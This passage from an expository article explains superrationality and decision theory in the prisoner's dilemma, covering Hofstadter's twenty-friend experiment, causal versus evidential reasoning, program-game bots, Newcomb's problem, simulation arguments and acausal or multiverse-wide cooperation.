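3. Rational players therefore choose alike, and the only possible results are 3 points each and 1 point each.
4. Each player prefers 3 points, so each cooperates.

Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. He does not claim that one player's choice affects another's. Someone who corrects their answer from 49 to 39 does not change the answers other people have sealed in envelopes, but should now expect the others to have written 39 too.

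Superrational players can also choose the same probability instead of the same move. If both cooperate with probability p, each averages 1 + 3p − p², which is highest when p is 1. In another of Hofstadter's games, each of 20 people can reply to claim a billion dollars, but wins only if nobody else replies. Nobody wins if everyone makes the same move, so superrational players each reply with probability 1/20, which gives a 38 per cent chance that someone wins.

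### An experiment with twenty friends

Hofstadter wrote to 20 friends and asked each to choose one move, which he would play for them against the other 19. The payoffs were $5, $3, $1 and $0, so each would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He told them to maximise their own winnings and not to consult anyone.

Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each (6 × 5 + 13 × 1) and the cooperators $15 (5 × 3).

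Hofstadter had expected most of the players to cooperate, and even those who did disappointed him, because they cooperated for reasons he considered wrong. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter later wished the letter had stressed that all the players were rational. The experiment therefore shows that few people find his argument on their own, but it does not show how people who accept the argument would behave.

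One defector, Scott Buresh, used his own mind to simulate the others. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated he would earn about three times as much by defecting. His forecast was right, but Hofstadter objected that this calculation favours defection for any number of cooperators, because it treats the player's own choice as independent of everyone else's.

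### How similar the players have to be

Exact agreement is not necessary. Let r be the probability that the other player chooses the same move, whichever move that is. A cooperator then expects 3r points and a defector expects r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when

3r > 5 − 4r, or r > 5/7,

which is about 71 per cent. The threshold is 3/4 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 2/3 with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

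The calculation requires the two players to be equally likely to make the same choice whether this player cooperates or defects. This fails if 90 per cent of people always defect, because most defectors will then meet another defector while most cooperators will also meet a defector. In general, if the other player cooperates with probability a when this player cooperates and probability b when this player defects, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3a > 1 + 4b.

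In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes how such a correlation can arise between strangers. A player who considers herself typical of some population, but does not know how cooperative its members are, learns something about them from her own choice. Suppose she at first considers every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Her estimate of the rate should rise to 2/3 if she cooperates and fall to 1/3 if she defects. That makes r 2/3, just short of the 5/7 needed to justify cooperation. To reach it, she would have to start out believing that most people probably choose alike, as Hofstadter argued that rational people do.

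In Neal's own example, two embezzlers can each either leave in place a payment of $1 million to the other or cancel it and take $1,000. The threshold for r is much lower here, at 50.05 per cent. Even a player who had seen 900 similar people split evenly between the two moves would learn enough from her own choice to put r above it.

In Hofstadter's experiment, a player could also consider how many of the other 19 would reach the same move by the same reasoning. If all the rest defected, cooperating would earn more than defecting if there were at least seven such players. If all the rest cooperated, there would have to be at least ten. By Hofstadter's account, nearly everyone missed the crucial step in his argument, so a superrational player who knew this would have defected.

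Players who expect others to think as they do can also become less confident about cooperating. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf proposed a game in which 20 people can each press a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. If the others decide independently, refraining earns more on average only when each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to refrain. A player who has slight doubts about refraining has to assume that the others have them too, which is a reason for more doubt.

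In an interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that it is hard to tell how similar two people are, even if they are siblings. The similarity between two copies of a program, such as the language model GPT-4, is much clearer.

### Whether similarity is a reason to cooperate

Two theories of rational choice disagree about these calculations. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what a person should expect after learning they have taken it. A causal decision theorist defects in the one-shot game, no matter how similar the opponent is, because the choice cannot affect the opponent's move. Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's friends, lost sleep over the problem and then defected for this reason. Howard compares the case for cooperating to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who avoids sin in order to have been saved.

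Evidential decision theorists reply that people who cooperate with similar players earn more. Neal responds by considering a population divided into groups. To illustrate this with the payoffs used here, suppose there are two equal-sized groups, and everyone plays against a random member of their own group.

| | Cooperator's average | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|
| Group where 90 per cent cooperate | 2.70 | 4.60 |
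| Group where 10 per cent cooperate | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Both groups together | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Cooperators do better overall because most of them belong to the cooperative group, but defectors do better within each group. The evidential theorist relies on the bottom row because a player who does not know her group learns about it by choosing, while the causal theorist relies on the rows above because choosing does not change her group. Neal sides with the causal theorist. He attributes the discomfort this causes to a moral intuition that does not apply to a game between purely selfish players.

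One objection to the evidential argument is that a player can examine her own inclinations before choosing. Once she knows them, she should learn nothing more about the other player from her choice. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that the two players may share a way of deliberating and not just an inclination. She can learn the result of that deliberation only by completing it, so her decision is still evidence about the other player.

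Functional decision theory gives a different reason to cooperate with a copy. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe the idea behind this family of theories. The agent chooses the result of its own reasoning as if settling a fact of logic, which determines its own action and that of anyone who reasons identically. These theories aim to avoid a supposed fault of evidential decision theory. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, giving up smoking would be good news about one's genes but would not protect against cancer. Unlike the gene, a copy's move depends on the agent's reasoning.

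In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a review of a book by Axelrod, the game theorist Ken Binmore calls Hofstadter's kind of argument the "Symmetry Fallacy" and attributes it to Anatol Rapoport. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, compares it to his mother's question, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He accepts that rational players of a symmetric game may choose alike, but argues that this results from each player comparing all the options, so it cannot rule any out beforehand. Each player finds that defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both defect. If the players could not choose differently from each other, there would be only one decision to make, and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

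Binmore and the causal theorists think a player should compare moves while holding the opponent's move fixed, whereas Hofstadter thinks the player should assume that the opponent's move will match whichever one the player chooses.

### Three ways in which choices can be linked

Howard built his program game as a model of the argument from similarity, so that he could study the argument without settling this dispute. He credits Binmore with the idea of players who wear their programs, encoded as numbers, on their foreheads. Two CliqueBots cooperate because they are alike, as Hofstadter's rational players do, but their programmers don't need Hofstadter's argument. If one programmer submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, so ordinary self-interest is enough reason to submit CliqueBot against it.

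Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. In the original version, a causal decision theorist takes both the closed box and the open box containing $1,000, because the choice cannot change whether the predictor has put $1 million in the closed box.

Now suppose the player has to submit a program that will choose, and the predictor reads the program before filling the box. Submitting a program that takes only the closed box causes the predictor to put in the million, so the causal theorist submits one. Before the 2013 tournament, a participant reported putting this version to a few people who would take both boxes in the original problem, and they said they would write a program that takes only one. Their answers are consistent because the submitted program affects the prediction, while a choice made after the prediction does not.

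Howard gives a similar example from the prisoner's dilemma. A fast program always has time to predict a slow opponent's move, and it copies that move. The slow program in effect faces Newcomb's problem, and its author does best by making it cooperate.

Submitting a program helps a causal theorist only if the predictor uses it. If the predictor ignores the program and examines the author's genes, the causal theorist submits a program that takes both boxes. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that if the prediction depends on the player's DNA at birth, no later promise can affect it. An evidential theorist would still submit a program that takes one box, because that choice is evidence that the author has the genes the predictor associates with taking one box.

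Superrational players cooperate without inspecting each other or each other's programs. Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem has the same structure, since nobody predicts what this particular player will do. The closed box is full if most people in the player's population would take only one box, so only the player's similarity to those people links the player's choice to the contents of the box.

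In acausal cooperation, the parties never interact, and each acts on its own model of the other. For example, each might help the other only if it predicts that the other would do the same. The parties can be very different, as long as their models are good enough. Neither can submit anything for the other to read, so neither can improve the other's model.

| | What links the choices | What causal decision theory recommends |
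|---|---|---|
| Program game | Each program reads or runs the other | Submit a program that rewards cooperation |
| Superrational cooperation | The players reason alike | Defect |
| Acausal cooperation | Each party has a model of the other | Defect, unless the player might be inside the model |

### A player who may be inside a simulation

The exception in the last row connects acausal cooperation to ordinary cause and effect. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an accurate simulation of the player's deliberation. The player cannot tell whether they are the real player or the simulated one, and considers each equally likely. In the real game, leaving the open box costs $1,000. In the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real one. As Neal calculates, the average gain from taking one box is

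½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

so even a causal theorist takes one box. An evidential theorist puts the gain at nearly $999,000, because the choice is also evidence that the other instance of the player will take one box. The two figures are compatible, since the causal gain arises twice, once for each instance.

The same reasoning works in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player who simulates nobody faces an ε-grounded FairBot, which runs a simulation with probability q = 1 − ε, and both are expecting to cooperate. In the real game, cooperating costs the player 2 points, because defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. In the simulation, cooperating makes the FairBot cooperate, which raises the real player's payoff from 0 to 3. An average game contains one real instance of the player and q simulated ones, so the probability of being in a simulation is q/(1 + q). Cooperating pays if

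3q/(1 + q) ≥ 2/(1 + q), or q ≥ 2/3.

This means that ε can be at most 1/3, which is the limit found earlier by comparing the opponent's possible programs from the outside.

The result depends on how the player assigns the probabilities. Another method starts with the probability q that a simulation takes place and splits it equally between the real and simulated instances, so the probability of being in the simulation is q/2. Cooperation then requires ε to be at most 1/5. If ε is 1/4, a causal player who uses this method will defect, even though always cooperating is the best policy to adopt in advance. Cooper and colleagues favour counting instances, because economists have proved that a causal player who does so never has a reason to abandon the best advance policy when all the simulations are exact copies.

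### Where the argument from simulation fails

A simulated player receives nothing, so the argument assumes that it cares what the real player gets. A simulated player that does not care should act as though it were real, which for a causal theorist means taking both boxes. Neal considers such indifference bizarre, since the two players have almost identical thoughts and neither knows which one it is. Someone who submits a program does not face this problem, because they want points in the real game and can write the program accordingly.

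Coarse predictions are a more serious problem. Neal imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian families where a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists or records of who eats spaghetti. This is far above the 50.05 per cent that an evidential theorist needs to take one box. But nobody has simulated the player, so the player has no chance of being in a simulation, and the causal theorist takes both boxes. The agent in Agent Simulates Predictor has no such chance either, because the predictor reasons about the agent without running it.

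Neal thinks only simulation could predict people almost perfectly, and doubts that anyone could simulate every person that well. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person, and a small error might change a hesitant person's choice. Programs on digital computers can be copied exactly, so they do not have this problem.

Cooper and colleagues explore a broader view, on which a player might identify with anything that behaves exactly as the player does, even if nobody ran a simulation. They prove that a causal player can then endorse the best advance policy whenever the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the player's probabilities. The approach can fail if the behaviour jumps, as when a partner cooperates only with players who are certain to cooperate. No fixed number of simulated moves can reliably distinguish a player who always cooperates from one who defects once in a thousand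 games. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable way of assigning these probabilities works for every problem with jumps.

A player also loses the causal reason to cooperate if it can tell that it is in the real game, for instance by checking a clock or its remaining steps. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins who wear shoes of different colours. A twin who looks down knows which twin she is, so however alike they are, she cannot suppose that she might be making her sister's choice.

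Running more simulations can weaken the incentive to cooperate fully. Neal considers a predictor that simulates the player three times and follows the majority. One simulation that takes both boxes makes no difference if the other two take only one, so the player does slightly better by occasionally taking both. In Newcomb's problem, the best such policy gains only eight cents. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that uses the same majority rule is much easier to exploit. A player who defects about 12 per cent of the time averages about 3.12 points against it, while the opponent averages about 2.72.

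### Mutual prediction with a reflective oracle

If both parties predict each other by simulation, each simulation again requires another, without end. Taylor's NicerBot avoids this by querying a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program cooperates with a probability above a given threshold, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

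The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will cooperate with probability above one half, then defect if the answer is yes and cooperate if it is no. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no would be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program cooperates with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Mathematicians have proved that consistent oracles of this kind exist, although no ordinary program can fully replace one.

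NicerBot gives its opponent the same average payoffs as the ε-grounded FairBot does, so cooperating with it is a best reply when ε is at most 1/3. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a slightly different NicerBot, whose probability of cooperating is ε higher than its opponent's, and objects that this version is not a best reply to itself. This version always cooperates with an opponent that defects with probability ε, so that opponent averages 3 + 2ε points.

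The post proposes a richer kind of prediction, in which each player learns what the opponent does, what the opponent predicted the player would do, what prediction by the player this was based on, and so on. A player can then check whether the opponent cooperated despite predicting defection, which is close to what Filan and Oesterheld wanted a program to find out about CooperateBot. The post uses this to build a version of PrudentBot that exploits CooperateBot but cooperates with a copy of itself and with a version of FairBot.

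A commenter doubted that real agents could use the scheme, because they would have to produce the predictions themselves. To protect themselves against opponents that follow the scheme in every finite chain of predictions but defect when the chain is infinite, they would also have to prove that the opponent follows the scheme. The commenter pointed out that they could use the same kind of proof to establish cooperation directly.

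### Cooperation across a multiverse

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld applies superrationality to civilisations too far apart to ever interact. If the universe is large enough, some of their inhabitants probably reason about decisions much as people on Earth do, and some care about what happens elsewhere. If a person decides to promote these distant reasoners' values as well as their own, that decision is evidence that similar reasoners are doing the same.

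A civilisation can gain from cooperating even if those it helps cannot help it in return. One civilisation may be able to help a second, which can help only a third, which can help the first. All three gain if their decisions are sufficiently correlated. Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the participants' values to get the most from such cooperation. The argument gives a causal decision theorist no reason to take part, since nothing done on Earth affects the other civilisations.

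Oesterheld distinguishes superrationality from acausal trade, in which each party models the other and cooperates only if the other does. Acausal trade leads to the same regress as the naive copying rule. Superrational players avoid the regress because they infer from their similarity that their decisions are correlated, without having to work them out. However, they can cooperate only with those who reason as they do.

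### Choosing partners and terms

In a program game, each program has an opponent and access to it. A party that wants to trade acausally has to guess which other parties exist, what they want and whether they would respond to its choice. For any party it imagines rewarding an action, it can imagine another punishing the same action, much as TrollBot rewards cooperation with DefectBot. It therefore has to estimate which kind is more common without observing either.

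An agent may also do better to ignore some potential partners, because a blackmailer, like StraightBot in Chicken, gains when the agent models it and gives in.

Modelling a partner also uses resources. Suppose that a party loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 3 if its partner helps, and let w be the probability that the partner helps only if it correctly predicts cooperation. Cooperating then gains 3w − 1 points on average, which is positive only if w is above 1/3. If w is 1/2, the gain is half a point, so the party should not model its partner if doing so would use up more than that. It could avoid modelling by cooperating with everyone, but a partner with a good model of it would then have no reason to help. CooperateBot has the same weakness under Fortnow's penalty for computing time. Rough statistical models take less computation, but a party cannot suspect that it is inside one, so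 the causal reason to cooperate disappears.

Finally, the parties have to settle on the same bargain without communicating. The folk theorems for program games already allow a wide range of outcomes, but programmers can at least discuss them beforehand. Even parties that all accept Oesterheld's weighted sum may disagree about the weights, because different values have no common unit. Suppose one party can give up 3 units of what it values to provide 4 units of what another party values. It should do so if it weights the units equally, but not if it counts the other party's units at half the value of its own. Each party has to guess which weights the others consider impartial, and none of them will learn whether it guessed correctly.
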